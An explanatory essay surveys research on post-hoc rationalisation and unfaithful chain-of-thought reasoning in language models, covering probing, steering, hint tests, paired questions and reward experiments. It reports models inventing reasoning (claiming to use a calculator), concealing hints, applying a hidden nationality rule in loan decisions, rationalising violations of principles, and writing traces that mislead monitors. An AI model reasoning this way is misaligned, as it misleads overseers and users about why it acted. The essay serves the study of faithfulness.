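# Post-hoc rationalisation in language model reasoning, and rewards for reasoning that follows from its evidence

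## What post-hoc rationalisation is and why it can arise

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue text it is given. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer a question. Sometimes this reasoning is a post-hoc rationalisation, which means that the answer was already fixed when the reasoning began, and the reasoning supports the answer without having determined it. Readers can miss this because they tend to assume that the model reached its answer through the reasoning it wrote.

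A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model made by their employer, Anthropic, for 36 + 59 in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got there, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers had also mapped the computation inside the network. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, near 92. Another worked out only the last digit, using a stored association between numbers ending in 6 and 9 and a sum ending in 5. Together the pathways gave 95, with no carried 1 in the mapped computation.

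According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, the mismatch probably arises because the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations that people have written, but has to learn to do sums without such a guide. The mapping method gave the researchers a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it works on a simplified stand-in for the network. The case shows that such a mismatch can happen, but not how often.

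### How an answer can precede its reasoning

In the sum example, the model gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation could hardly have caused the answer. Reasoning written before the answer is a harder case. It may not have caused the answer either, and understanding why requires a rough idea of how a model writes.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the network runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers (a forward pass) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text the model writes this way between the question and its final answer.

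A reasoning trace can help a model reach its answer. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, and *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single pass therefore cannot carry out a search whose length depends on the problem. If the model writes down a partial result, later passes can build on it, and the model can write more steps for harder problems. This is consistent with *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (Wang, Dong and Lei, 2026), which concludes from earlier studies that written reasoning helps most on mathematical and symbolic tasks and much less elsewhere.

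But a model can do a lot of computation in a single pass. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" without writing any reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues found an intermediate step inside the network that represented Texas, alongside a more direct link from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas step and activated California in its place, the model produced "Sacramento". The same model also plans text in advance. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", it had "rabbit" active as a candidate rhyme before it started the second line, and the candidate influenced how it wrote that line. The researchers saw this sort of planning in about half the poems they examined. A model could write a reasoning trace in the same way, towards an answer it already holds.

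Post-hoc rationalisation can arise because the model has access to the question as well as the trace when it writes its final answer, so it can take the answer from the question and bypass the trace. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) notes that reasoning may come before an answer without causing it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide direct evidence in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. On most of their tasks, they could predict a model's answer from its internal activity just before the reasoning began.

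### Why training does not rule it out

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a large corpus. They then train it to reason using imitation, rewards for the final answer, rewards from a judge, or a mixture. None of these methods requires the reasoning trace to determine the answer.

Imitation training adjusts a network's weights, its numerical settings, until worked solutions become probable continuations of the questions they answer. The network is judged on how well it matches the text of those solutions, token by token. If it can already answer a question without working through it, it may produce text that looks like a worked solution separately from how it gets the answer, and still match just as well. Some of the solutions used in training were themselves written after the answer was known. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought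 Generation* (2026) examines traces that a model writes for an answer it has already been given, and *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that researchers deliberately trained to justify an answer printed in its prompt.

Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of worked solutions. The model being trained, here called the reasoner, writes many attempts at a question. A reward function scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in high-scoring attempts more probable. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, or is the one the trainers want.

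A little notation makes the gap visible. Let x be the question, z the trace and y the answer. Let p(y | x, z) be the probability that the reasoner gives answer y after writing trace z, and R(x, y) the reward for that answer. The expected reward for writing trace z is then

Σ_y p(y | x, z) · R(x, y)

Suppose the question alone determines the answer, so that p(y | x, z) is the same for every trace z. The sum is then also the same for every trace, so a careful derivation, a muddled one and a page of padding all receive equal reward, and training does not favour the careful one. If the reasoner cannot answer the question without working through it, the sum does vary with z, and training favours traces that raise the chance of a right answer. This encourages useful reasoning, but it does not encourage the reasoner to write down everything that influenced the answer.

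Cox and colleagues suggest that limited computation encourages post-hoc rationalisation. A model already confident in an answer gains little by deriving it again, and if an error in its reasoning contradicts that answer, it may do better to keep the answer and disregard the reasoning. This is more an argument about incentives than a finding. Their main experiments used models that had not been trained to reason with reinforcement learning, and they had little success changing one reasoning model's answers by altering its internal activity.

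The remaining option is to have a judge, either a model or a person, read the trace and score it, and to use that score as the reward. Unlike an outcome reward, this score takes the reasoning into account, but the judge sees only text. In arithmetic or formal proof, a judge can check each step mechanically. Elsewhere it must grade against a rubric, which Nwadike and colleagues treat as a weaker kind of evidence. In both cases, a step can pass even if the network never used it. Rewarding traces for reading well will also encourage the model to produce convincing text, and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) contains an early warning that the demand for convincing explanations may lead to less accurate ones.

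### Correct, valid, faithful and plausible

Much confusion in this area comes from conflating four properties. Correctness concerns only whether the answer is right. Nwadike and colleagues call reasoning valid when each step is right by the rules of its subject and the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. Reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reflects what determined the answer. Plausibility depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) defines it as how convincing an explanation appears, or how well it agrees with human reasoning.

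An answer can be correct even when the reasoning behind it is faulty. For example, "All odd numbers are prime, and 17 is odd, so 17 is prime" reaches a true conclusion from a false premise.

Reasoning can be valid without being faithful. In the example of the carried 1, every step Claude wrote was correct and led to 95, but the network had computed the answer in a different way.

Faithful reasoning can be wrong. In one of Lanham and colleagues' test questions, 30% of an invented people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of all the people have at least four. The researchers replaced 24% with 20% in the trace, and the model then calculated 6% and picked a wrong option. The model's answer followed from the altered figure, and a reader could have found the error in the trace.

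Plausible reasoning may not describe how a model reached its answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was working on the cosine of 23423, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had none, and Lindsey and colleagues saw no sign of any calculation, though they allow that their method could have missed one. A faithful account can also be unconvincing. When the model added 36 and 59, "About 92, ending in 5, so 95" would have been a fairly faithful report of how it got the sum, but most teachers would not have accepted that explanation.

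### Why it matters, and when it does not

People check the reasons for a conclusion to decide whether to believe it. This works if the reasons produced the conclusion, because a mistake in one then tends to show up in the other. If the model already had its conclusion and fitted the reasons to it, the reasons would have been about as convincing for a wrong conclusion, so finding them convincing is little evidence that the conclusion is right.

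Lindsey and colleagues produced a clear example of this when they gave Claude the same cosine problem and added that a person had worked it out by hand and got 4. The researchers found that, inside the network, the model worked backwards from that answer. Its next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 and wrote the result, 0.8, as the value of the cosine. When they changed the suggested answer, the trace changed to arrive at the new one. When the problem was the square root of 0.64, which the model could compute, it kept to the right answer whatever they suggested. The cosine trace is an example of motivated reasoning, which is reasoning bent towards a conclusion because training rewarded that conclusion or somebody wants it. Motivated reasoning is one cause of post-hoc rationalisation, and a confident guess with no motive behind it is another.

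Readers do not reliably recognise post-hoc rationalisation. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which people often found a model's explanation of a wrong answer persuasive, and they worry that such explanations make errors harder to notice.

Reasoning can be post-hoc and still be faithful, as Lanham and colleagues note. On an easy question, a model may know the answer and then explain it correctly, much as a doctor recognises chickenpox at a glance and lists the signs afterwards. In their tests, which used an older model, the effect of the trace varied greatly with the type of question. On grade-school science questions, the trace changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time, and on the easier set the model was right 96% of the time with or without it. On algebra word problems, the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time and raised accuracy from 28%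 to 43%. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in two large reasoning models. Their answers were settled early on recall questions but developed along with the trace on hard science questions, though this was clearer in one model than in the other.

Explaining an answer after the fact is harmless when the answer is right and the explanation gives sound grounds for it, provided nobody mistakes those grounds for a record of the computation. It is harmful when the answer is wrong and the explanation hides the error, or when the explanation omits something that determined the answer, and the harmful kind can look identical to the harmless kind. Cox and colleagues make a similar distinction. In their account, sticking to an early belief is efficient if the belief is correct, but if it is false, the model invents premises or draws a conclusion that its premises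 do not support.

A trace can be unfaithful even when the model needed it to reach the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, studied hard medical diagnoses that a model had a less than 1% chance of getting right without a trace, which rules out an answer settled beforehand. They compared how often the model reached the right diagnosis with and without a given fact about the patient. If it succeeds in 50 attempts out of 100 with the fact and in 40 without it, then the fact influenced at least 10 of the 50 successes. Measured this way, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and the traces almost never mentioned that influence. A model might, for instance, need the trace to convert laboratory values into familiar units, and then choose between diagnoses in a single forward pass that is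 influenced by another attribute. Post-hoc rationalisation is therefore only one kind of unfaithful reasoning, and eliminating it would leave others.

One family of remedies restricts what the judge sees. An evidence-only judge reads the evidence or the reasoning without the stated conclusion, and in some schemes without the question or the source either. The reasoner earns a reward if the judge can reach the answer from that material alone. This should penalise reasons that persuade only a reader who already knows the conclusion, though the judge could also reach the answer from reasons that the reasoner never used.

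## Answers that can be predicted before the reasoning begins

How much it helps to reward reasoning that follows from its evidence depends on how often a model settles on its answer before it starts to reason. The earliest tests for this used the model's written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues cut a reasoning trace short after each sentence and asked the model for its answer. If the model gave its eventual answer early on, they treated the rest of the trace as post-hoc. The test is simple, but an answer that stops changing halfway through may depend entirely on the reasoning in the first half.

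Other researchers added a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" to a multiple-choice question and checked whether a model that switched to A mentioned the professor in its trace. Miles Turpin and colleagues planted similar cues in 2023, and the models justified the biased answers without mentioning the cues. Yanda Chen and colleagues gave hints to reasoning models in 2025. According to Cox and colleagues, those models disclosed using the hint less than 20% of the time.

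### Reading the answer from the network

Cox and colleagues looked inside the network instead. They asked five fairly small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families four kinds of yes/no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism (a man at the battle of Iwo Jima speaks into his iPhone), whether a statement follows from a short logic puzzle, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers took their reading at the final colon, before the model had written anything.

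When a network processes a token, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers that researchers fit to predict something. To build theirs, Cox and colleagues took 500 questions from each task, let the model reason and answer, and sorted the questions by the answer it ended up giving. They then averaged the activations at the colon for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

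w = μ_yes − μ_no

The result, w, is a direction in the space of activations. The researchers predicted the answer to a new question by measuring how closely the model's activations on that question pointed along w. A probe this simple can hardly compute the answer itself, so if it predicts well, the activations must already contain information about the answer. The researchers also shuffled which option carried the letter A, so the probe could not succeed by detecting a preference for one letter.

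They scored the probes by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. The AUC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question that the model will answer "yes" than to a randomly chosen question that it will answer "no". A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

On anachronisms and social questions, the AUC was at least 0.988 for every model. It ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 on sport and from 0.69 to 0.88 on the logic puzzles. Written reasoning also raised accuracy most on the puzzles, which suggests that the models worked out more of those answers while writing. The table compares the measures for Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the five models. Its last two columns give the share of 50 correct answers that changed when the researchers replaced the trace with an ellipsis, or with an edited version that pointed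 to the opposite answer.

| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Probe AUC | Changed when trace removed | Changed when trace misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Logic puzzles | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |
| Social questions | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |

### Changing the answer by steering

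A probe can predict an answer from information that the network never uses. To find out whether the direction w had any influence, Cox and colleagues added it to the activations while the model wrote, a technique called steering. At one layer, for every token after the prompt, they replaced the activations x with

x + αw

where α sets the strength of the push. A positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". They tried this on questions that the model had answered correctly and raised the strength in steps, stopping when they could no longer extract an answer from the output.

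Any large disturbance might make a model answer badly, so the researchers needed a control. For each question, they steered the model along a random direction at right angles to w and of the same length. This also changed many answers, but the flip rate tended to level off near 50%, which is what guessing would produce on a yes/no question. Steering along w flipped more answers than the control for every model and task. The gap was widest in the two largest models, mainly because random steering disturbed them less.

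The researchers then had another model, GPT-5-mini, judge whether each trace that ended in a false answer contained a false premise and whether its conclusion followed from its premises. In what they call confabulation, a premise is false but the conclusion follows. For example, one model that was steered towards "plausible" on a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi wrote that he is a basketball player. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow. One model correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that they were the cheapest.

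Many traces had both faults, a combination the researchers label hallucination. In a random sample of 200 classified traces, GPT-5-mini labelled 108 as hallucination, 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment. It labelled the other five as sound, which must be a mistake, since their answers were wrong. When it classified the same 200 again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time. Hallucination became more common as the push grew stronger, so some of these traces probably reflect damage to the model more than rationalisation of a false belief.

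Cox and colleagues considered whether steering changes the answer by changing the content of the trace. They cite non-entailment as evidence against this, because in those cases the reasoning stays correct but the answer changes. But they steered the model at every token it wrote, including the answer, so they acknowledge that steering may have changed the answer directly. Confabulation doesn't rule out an effect through the trace either, because a model that has just written that Messi plays basketball could reach the wrong answer by following its own reasoning. They claim to have found a direction that is present before the reasoning and can influence the answer, and they leave open whether steering alters an earlier commitment.

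Probing and steering both worked less well on OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model the researchers tested. The probes did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms, where the AUC still exceeded 0.9. Steering flipped hardly more answers than the control, even on anachronisms. The researchers suspect that the trace does more to determine the answer in such models, because their training rewards useful traces. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model and one steering method.

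### Hints and the strength of the first belief

The models in these experiments had no particular motive to choose one answer over the other. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes and hints to look for motivated reasoning. They asked three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. They called a response motivated if the hint made the model switch to the hinted option, resistant if the model kept a different answer, and aligned if the model would have chosen the hinted option anyway. For two of the three types of hint, they discarded traces that mentioned the hint.

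Before the model had written any reasoning, non-linear probes could distinguish responses that would turn out to be motivated from the rest with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. Such probes can detect more complicated patterns than a weighted sum can. The scores are well above chance but far below the near-perfect ones for anachronisms, though this task is harder because the probe has to predict whether the hint will change the model's answer. Part of what it detects may be the model's initial uncertainty.

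The researchers compared the probes with GPT-5-nano, a small model that read the prompt, the whole trace and the answer, and judged whether the hint had swayed the result. On the narrower task of separating motivated responses from aligned ones, probes applied before the trace did about as well as GPT-5-nano. Probes applied after the trace did better, though only slightly for Llama 3.1 8B. A stronger model than GPT-5-nano might have closed some of the gap.

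Another probe predicted which option the hint had favoured. In one layer of Qwen-3-8B, a model that reasons before it answers, the probe was right 99% of the time at the start of the trace. Its accuracy fell to near chance in the middle and rose to 95% at the end. The model may have returned to the hint before answering. But probes could also recover the hinted option when the model had rejected it, so finding the hint in the activations does not show that the model followed it.

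Whether a hint or a trace can change an answer should depend on how firmly the model held its first view. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied this in three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that support what one already believes. They took a model's prior belief to be the probability p_i that it gave to each of n options when it had to answer without reasoning, and measured the strength of that belief by its normalised entropy:

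H = −(1 / log n) · Σ_i p_i log p_i

H is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one option and 1 when it spreads the probability evenly, so a low H means a strong belief. In the main case, where Mistral-7B answered common-sense questions, a strong belief went with shorter traces that had more words explaining the favoured answer and fewer rejecting the others. These traces were also more likely to support the model's original answer, and their quality was less closely related to how much they helped the final prediction.

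Some of this is consistent with competent reasoning, since a model that is confident and right should produce a trace that supports its first answer. The bias is clearer where the model was confident and wrong, because it still tended to keep its answer after reasoning. The correlations come from averages over groups of similar questions, which makes a trend easier to see but overstates how well entropy predicts the outcome on a single question.

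Wan and colleagues also gave one model a trace written by another. They chose cases where the trace contained enough to reach the writing model's answer and the reading model had initially preferred a different one. The reading model adopted the trace's answer 57% to 83% of the time when its own belief was weak, and still did so 38% to 51% of the time when its belief was strong, depending on the models and the questions. Some of the resistance to the trace may have been justified, since the trace could be wrong.

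### Questions that cannot share an answer

These experiments all required access to the network, a planted hint or an altered trace. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) instead used pairs of ordinary questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no. If a model keeps answering no to both and gives a different argument each time, the arguments probably don't decide the answer.

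Gemini 2.5 Flash often contradicted itself when comparing the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it compared their hemispheres and correctly said no. It gave that answer in 198 of 200 attempts. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly said no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it argued that places on different continents are not south of one another in any meaningful sense.

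The researchers built 4,834 such pairs about places, people, books, films and similar subjects, and collected ten responses to each question. They flagged a pair only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, its answers to that type of question leaned towards yes or no by at least 5%, and the right answer to the question it did worse on went against that lean. The models were current in 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the rates below are not estimates for the models of late 2026.

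| Model | Pairs flagged | Model | Pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (pretrained only) | 3.25% | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64,000 thinking tokens) | 0.25% |
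| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1,024 thinking tokens) | 0.04% |

Models that reason at length mostly did well, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more flagged pairs with a budget of 64,000 thinking tokens than with 1,024. It often declined to answer for lack of information with the smaller budget, but sometimes invented reasons for a yes or a no with the larger one.

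A human check suggested that about 2% of the pairs were still ambiguous, which is more than the share flagged for nine of the sixteen entries. An ambiguous pair is flagged only if the model's answers also lean in the required direction, and Arcuschin and colleagues think such cases are too rare to explain the results. But ambiguity could account for a good part of the best models' low rates.

The researchers also discuss a rival explanation, that rewording a question may change which facts the model recalls, and those facts may then lead it to a different answer without any rationalisation. In the typical model, 52% of the flagged pairs involved inconsistent facts but no change of argument, so this explanation could fit them. The researchers doubt it even there, because the model often got the fact right for one question and wrong for its reverse. In another 18%, the facts stayed the same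 and only the argument changed, which a difference in recall cannot explain.

The paired test also misses a lot of post-hoc reasoning, because a model that knows both answers in advance and justifies each correctly never contradicts itself. This is why Cox and colleagues could predict the model's answer before it began reasoning on most of their tasks, while Arcuschin and colleagues flagged only a small percentage of pairs. The test detects the harmful cases, where a hidden leaning leads the model to a wrong answer.

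Arcuschin and colleagues found a related fault in how models reason about hard mathematics problems. One problem asked for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example for n = 2, which failed, then claimed that "careful examination" ruled out every n above 1. The answer was right, but the trace did not prove it. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a separate conversation, it judged the step invalid.

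### What a predictable answer leaves open

A probe can predict a model's final answers with a high AUC even when the reasoning improves some of them. Suppose a model makes a first guess on 100 questions and its reasoning then corrects ten of them. A probe that read only the first guess would still match the final answer on the other 90, even though those ten corrections might be the entire benefit of reasoning.

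The results for Gemma 2 9B on sport look rather like this. The probe's AUC was 0.956, yet writing a trace raised accuracy by 11 percentage points, and replacing the trace with an ellipsis changed 52% of the correct answers tested. The 52% figure probably overstates the trace's importance. The model got 78% of questions right when properly prompted for an answer alone, so the ellipsis itself may have caused some of the changes. But the gain in accuracy would be hard to explain if the trace had no effect.

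For Anachronisms, probes predicted the answers almost perfectly, and removing the trace rarely changed them. But when Cox and colleagues substituted a trace that pointed the other way without stating an answer, the five models changed their answers 52% to 78% of the time. They describe the model as holding its early answer "defeasibly", meaning that the answer can still change. This suggests that the models did not need their own reasoning to reach the answer, but were influenced by reasoning that contradicted it.

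Getting the same answer without the trace also doesn't show that the model had that answer before the trace began. Removing the trace changed at most 20% of answers on the logic puzzles, where the probes did worst, but the model still had the question and could work out an answer when asked for one.

Hint experiments can be misread in a similar way. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because no short text can mention everything that influenced a network. They first reproduced the usual result in three small models, where at least 80% of the traces that followed a hint did not mention it. When they replaced those traces with an ellipsis, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one. The models had therefore been relying on some of the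 traces that the hint test marks as unfaithful.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled more traces per question. With 16 attempts, Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once. The other two small models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts barely helped when the hint was hidden metadata or a visual marker. They think the rise with the professor hint suggests that the models often leave out an influence they are able to report. Someone who reads only one trace may therefore miss that influence.

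Their most useful test separates two routes by which a hint can reach the answer. Let x be the plain question and x_h the question with the hint. Let z and z_h be the traces that the model writes for each, and p_h the probability it gives to the hinted answer. Then, averaged over questions,

direct effect = p_h(x_h, z) − p_h(x, z)

indirect effect = p_h(x, z_h) − p_h(x, z)

To measure the hint's direct effect, the researchers showed the model the hint alongside a trace written without it. To measure the indirect effect, they removed the hint but kept the trace the model had written after seeing it. If the trace did not affect the answer, the indirect effect would be zero.

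With the professor hint, it was above zero for all three small models on every set of questions, even though the traces did not mention the professor. Metadata that gave away the answer acted mostly directly, while the visual marker acted mostly through the trace. In Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the trace written under the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

Zaman and Srivastava relied on a model that was poor at detecting mentions of the hint. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. However, they reached the same conclusion when they repeated the ellipsis test on traces that contained none of the hint's words.

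An indirect effect shows that the trace affected the answer, but not that the trace accurately describes how the model reached it. A model might adopt the professor's suggestion, write an argument slanted towards it, and then become more confident because of that argument. Someone who read only the argument could not tell that the professor's opinion had shaped it.

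## Training that teaches a model to justify a fixed answer

Training can influence a model much as a hint planted in its prompt does, but a reader can see the hint, while nobody can see an influence that acts through the model's weights. This can happen when developers reward a behaviour and later tell the model to avoid it, or when they train a model on reasoning whose writer already knew the answer.

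### Rewards that conflict with later instructions

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied what a model writes when its instructions forbid what its training rewarded. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model, to reason before answering in five settings. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, using 300 prompts from HarmBench. In two others, the model had to recommend either a safe option or a risky one, and in the last two, either an immediate payoff or a larger, delayed one. They rewarded a different preference in each of these four settings, using a separate training run for each.

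For each training question, the model wrote 16 responses. The algorithm then made responses like the highest-scoring one more likely and responses like the lowest-scoring one less likely, and repeated this for ten rounds. On the choice tasks, the score depended only on the option the model recommended, apart from a small penalty for bad formatting. On HarmBench, another copy of Llama scored how fully the model complied. At first the model refused to explain how to rob a bank at gunpoint, but after four rounds it supplied a plan.

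Howe and Carroll then tested the model with a "constitution" in its prompt, a list of principles that required the opposite of what they had rewarded. For instance, a model trained to prefer immediate payoffs was told to favour long-term benefit. In all five settings, the model broke the principles more often as training went on, and it increasingly misread them or played them down in its traces. In one trace, it justified taking the immediate payoff by writing, "I may not even need it in a year". In another, it concluded that a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would lead to social change.

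To measure this, the researchers gave a more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the principles, the question and the trace. It scored each trace from 1 (fully genuine reasoning) to 5 (fully motivated reasoning), checking for signs such as logical jumps and vague statements. The average score rose steadily during training, while the share of fully genuine traces fell along with obedience to the principles. The researchers ran each experiment once and graphed the rise without error bars, so its direction is better established than its size. Many traces probably also revealed to the judge that the model was about to break the principles, so some of the rise may reflect disobedience more than worse arguments.

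One of the researchers checked the judge by scoring 50 traces from the eighth round of one setting. The researcher's score matched the judge's exactly in 27 cases and was within one point in 46. In one case, the two scores were at opposite ends of the scale.

On the choice tasks, the main prompt asked the model what it thought the right answer was before it worked through the principles, which invites post-hoc reasoning. Howe and Carroll reply that the model wrote everything in one go and was told from the start that it would have to satisfy the principles. They also tried simply telling the model to follow the principles. It followed them more often on average, but motivated reasoning still usually increased with training, though less smoothly.

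### A small judge and a larger one

Companies often use small, cheap models to monitor the output of larger ones. To imitate this, Howe and Carroll asked Llama 3 8B, without their extra training, whether each response respected the spirit of the principles. It judged each response once with the trace and once with only the final answer. They counted the cases where it caught a violation from the answer alone but approved the same response after reading the trace. These cases became more common during training in all five settings. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the judge, there were never more than two such cases among about 60 test questions.

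Some of the increase for the small judge is expected, because the model broke the principles more often later in training, so there were more violations to miss. The count also excludes violations that the judge caught only because it had read the trace, so it does not show whether traces made the judge worse overall. It does show that reading a trace can change a judge's verdict from correct to incorrect. Passing difficult cases to a larger judge might not help, because a small judge misled by a trace may not identify the case as difficult.

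This is a warning for evidence-only judges. In these cases, the answer exposed the violation and the reasoning hid it.

The experiment leaves open whether the reasoning was post-hoc. Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, because a model could reach a bad conclusion through distorted steps and record those steps accurately. They believe their tasks did not require written reasoning, but they did not test whether the model had settled on its answer before it began writing. They doubt that a leading developer would train a model entirely on examples that contradict its principles, and they do not know what would happen if only 5% of the examples did.

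### A rule that the model follows but does not state

*Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary write-up from 2025, describes an experiment in which the reward conflicted with the instructions during training. Researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights, to decide on applications for $5,000 loans. They asked the model whether the applicant was likely to repay, but rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American.

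The model learned this rule within about 150 training steps and followed it in about 99.5% of 2,000 new cases. It never gave nationality as a reason. About 44% of its responses mentioned nationality, usually while summarising the application, compared with 43% before training.

The researchers gave the model two loan applications that differed only in nationality. Each came from a 65-year-old administrator who earned $63,265 and spent $64,355 a year. For the Canadian, the model called the loan relatively small and the deficit a minor concern. For the American, it called the same loan "a significant portion of the annual income", said the deficit suggested financial strain, and treated his age as a problem because he might soon retire. Either trace might convince a reader who saw it alone, and the bias is visible only when the two are compared.

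Training did not correct this because an outcome reward is no higher for a trace that states the rule than for one that cites the applicant's finances. Reinforcement learning can also strengthen only what the model sometimes writes, and this model hardly ever cited nationality at the start of training.

The researchers found some support for this when they tried rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income. Training made traces that relied on an attribute more common if they had tended to reach the rewarded answer beforehand, and rarer if they had tended to reach the wrong one. The changes were modest, and except under one of the income rules, the model rarely stated the attribute that now determined its decisions.

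A rule that favoured applicants who spent more than they earned produced a different kind of rationalisation. The model called a $90 surplus too small to support a loan, but described a $940 deficit as not significant. GPT-4o-mini, which judged the traces one at a time, counted them as openly using net income and did not detect that the first model was applying the criterion backwards.

The researchers also tested whether the answer depended on the trace. They took 1,200 responses whose traces did not mention nationality and switched the nationality in the prompt while keeping the trace unchanged. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the researchers concluded that nationality influenced the decision mostly through the trace.

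A commenter on the write-up suggested that the model might decide from the nationality, write a matching justification, and then read its decision back from that text because this is easier than finding one word in the prompt. Another pointed out that the traces seemed to end with something close to a recommendation, such as saying that the applicant would probably repay. In reply, one of the researchers deleted the second half of each trace and let the model finish it. Only about 37% of the recommendations then stayed the same, so the model usually reversed the argument to suit the new nationality.

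The trace in this experiment therefore had high causal importance, because changing it would often have changed the answer, but it was still a rationalisation of a decision based on nationality. According to *Do models say what they learn?*, Farquhar and colleagues found something similar in 2025 when they made a model rewrite each application without the nationality and then decide from the rewritten version alone. The model learned to describe applicants of one nationality favourably and those of the other unfavourably.

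The loan experiment used only one chat model, whose earlier training may have discouraged it from citing nationality. The task also needed no reasoning, since a single word gave the answer. A behaviour that takes several steps to work out might be harder for a model to learn unless it writes some of those steps down.

### Reasoning written from a known answer

Training by imitation needs worked solutions, which are scarce. Developers can easily find questions with known answers, but paying people to write out the reasoning is expensive, and software can generate it from templates only if someone already has a general method for solving the problems. Developers can instead show a language model the question and the answer and have it write the reasoning that connects them.

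Zelikman, Wu and colleagues developed an early version of this method in *STaR* (2022). They gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, a few worked examples and had it reason through a large set of questions. They kept the traces that ended in the right answer, trained the original model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model. This loop eventually stalls because the model learns nothing from questions it cannot answer.

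For those questions, the researchers marked the right answer in the prompt and asked for the reasoning again, which they called "rationalization". One worked example asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct. The explanation given is that the answer should be somewhere that holds groceries before checkout, and that a grocery cart makes the most sense. The researchers removed the mark from the question before training, so the model learned from the reasoning as if it had produced it without help.

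The extra step raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge. The same model trained to give answers without reasoning reached 60.0%. On grade-school mathematics, the step raised accuracy only slightly, from 10.1% to 10.7%, but it contributed traces for just 0.5% of the training questions there, compared with 8.5% on CommonsenseQA.

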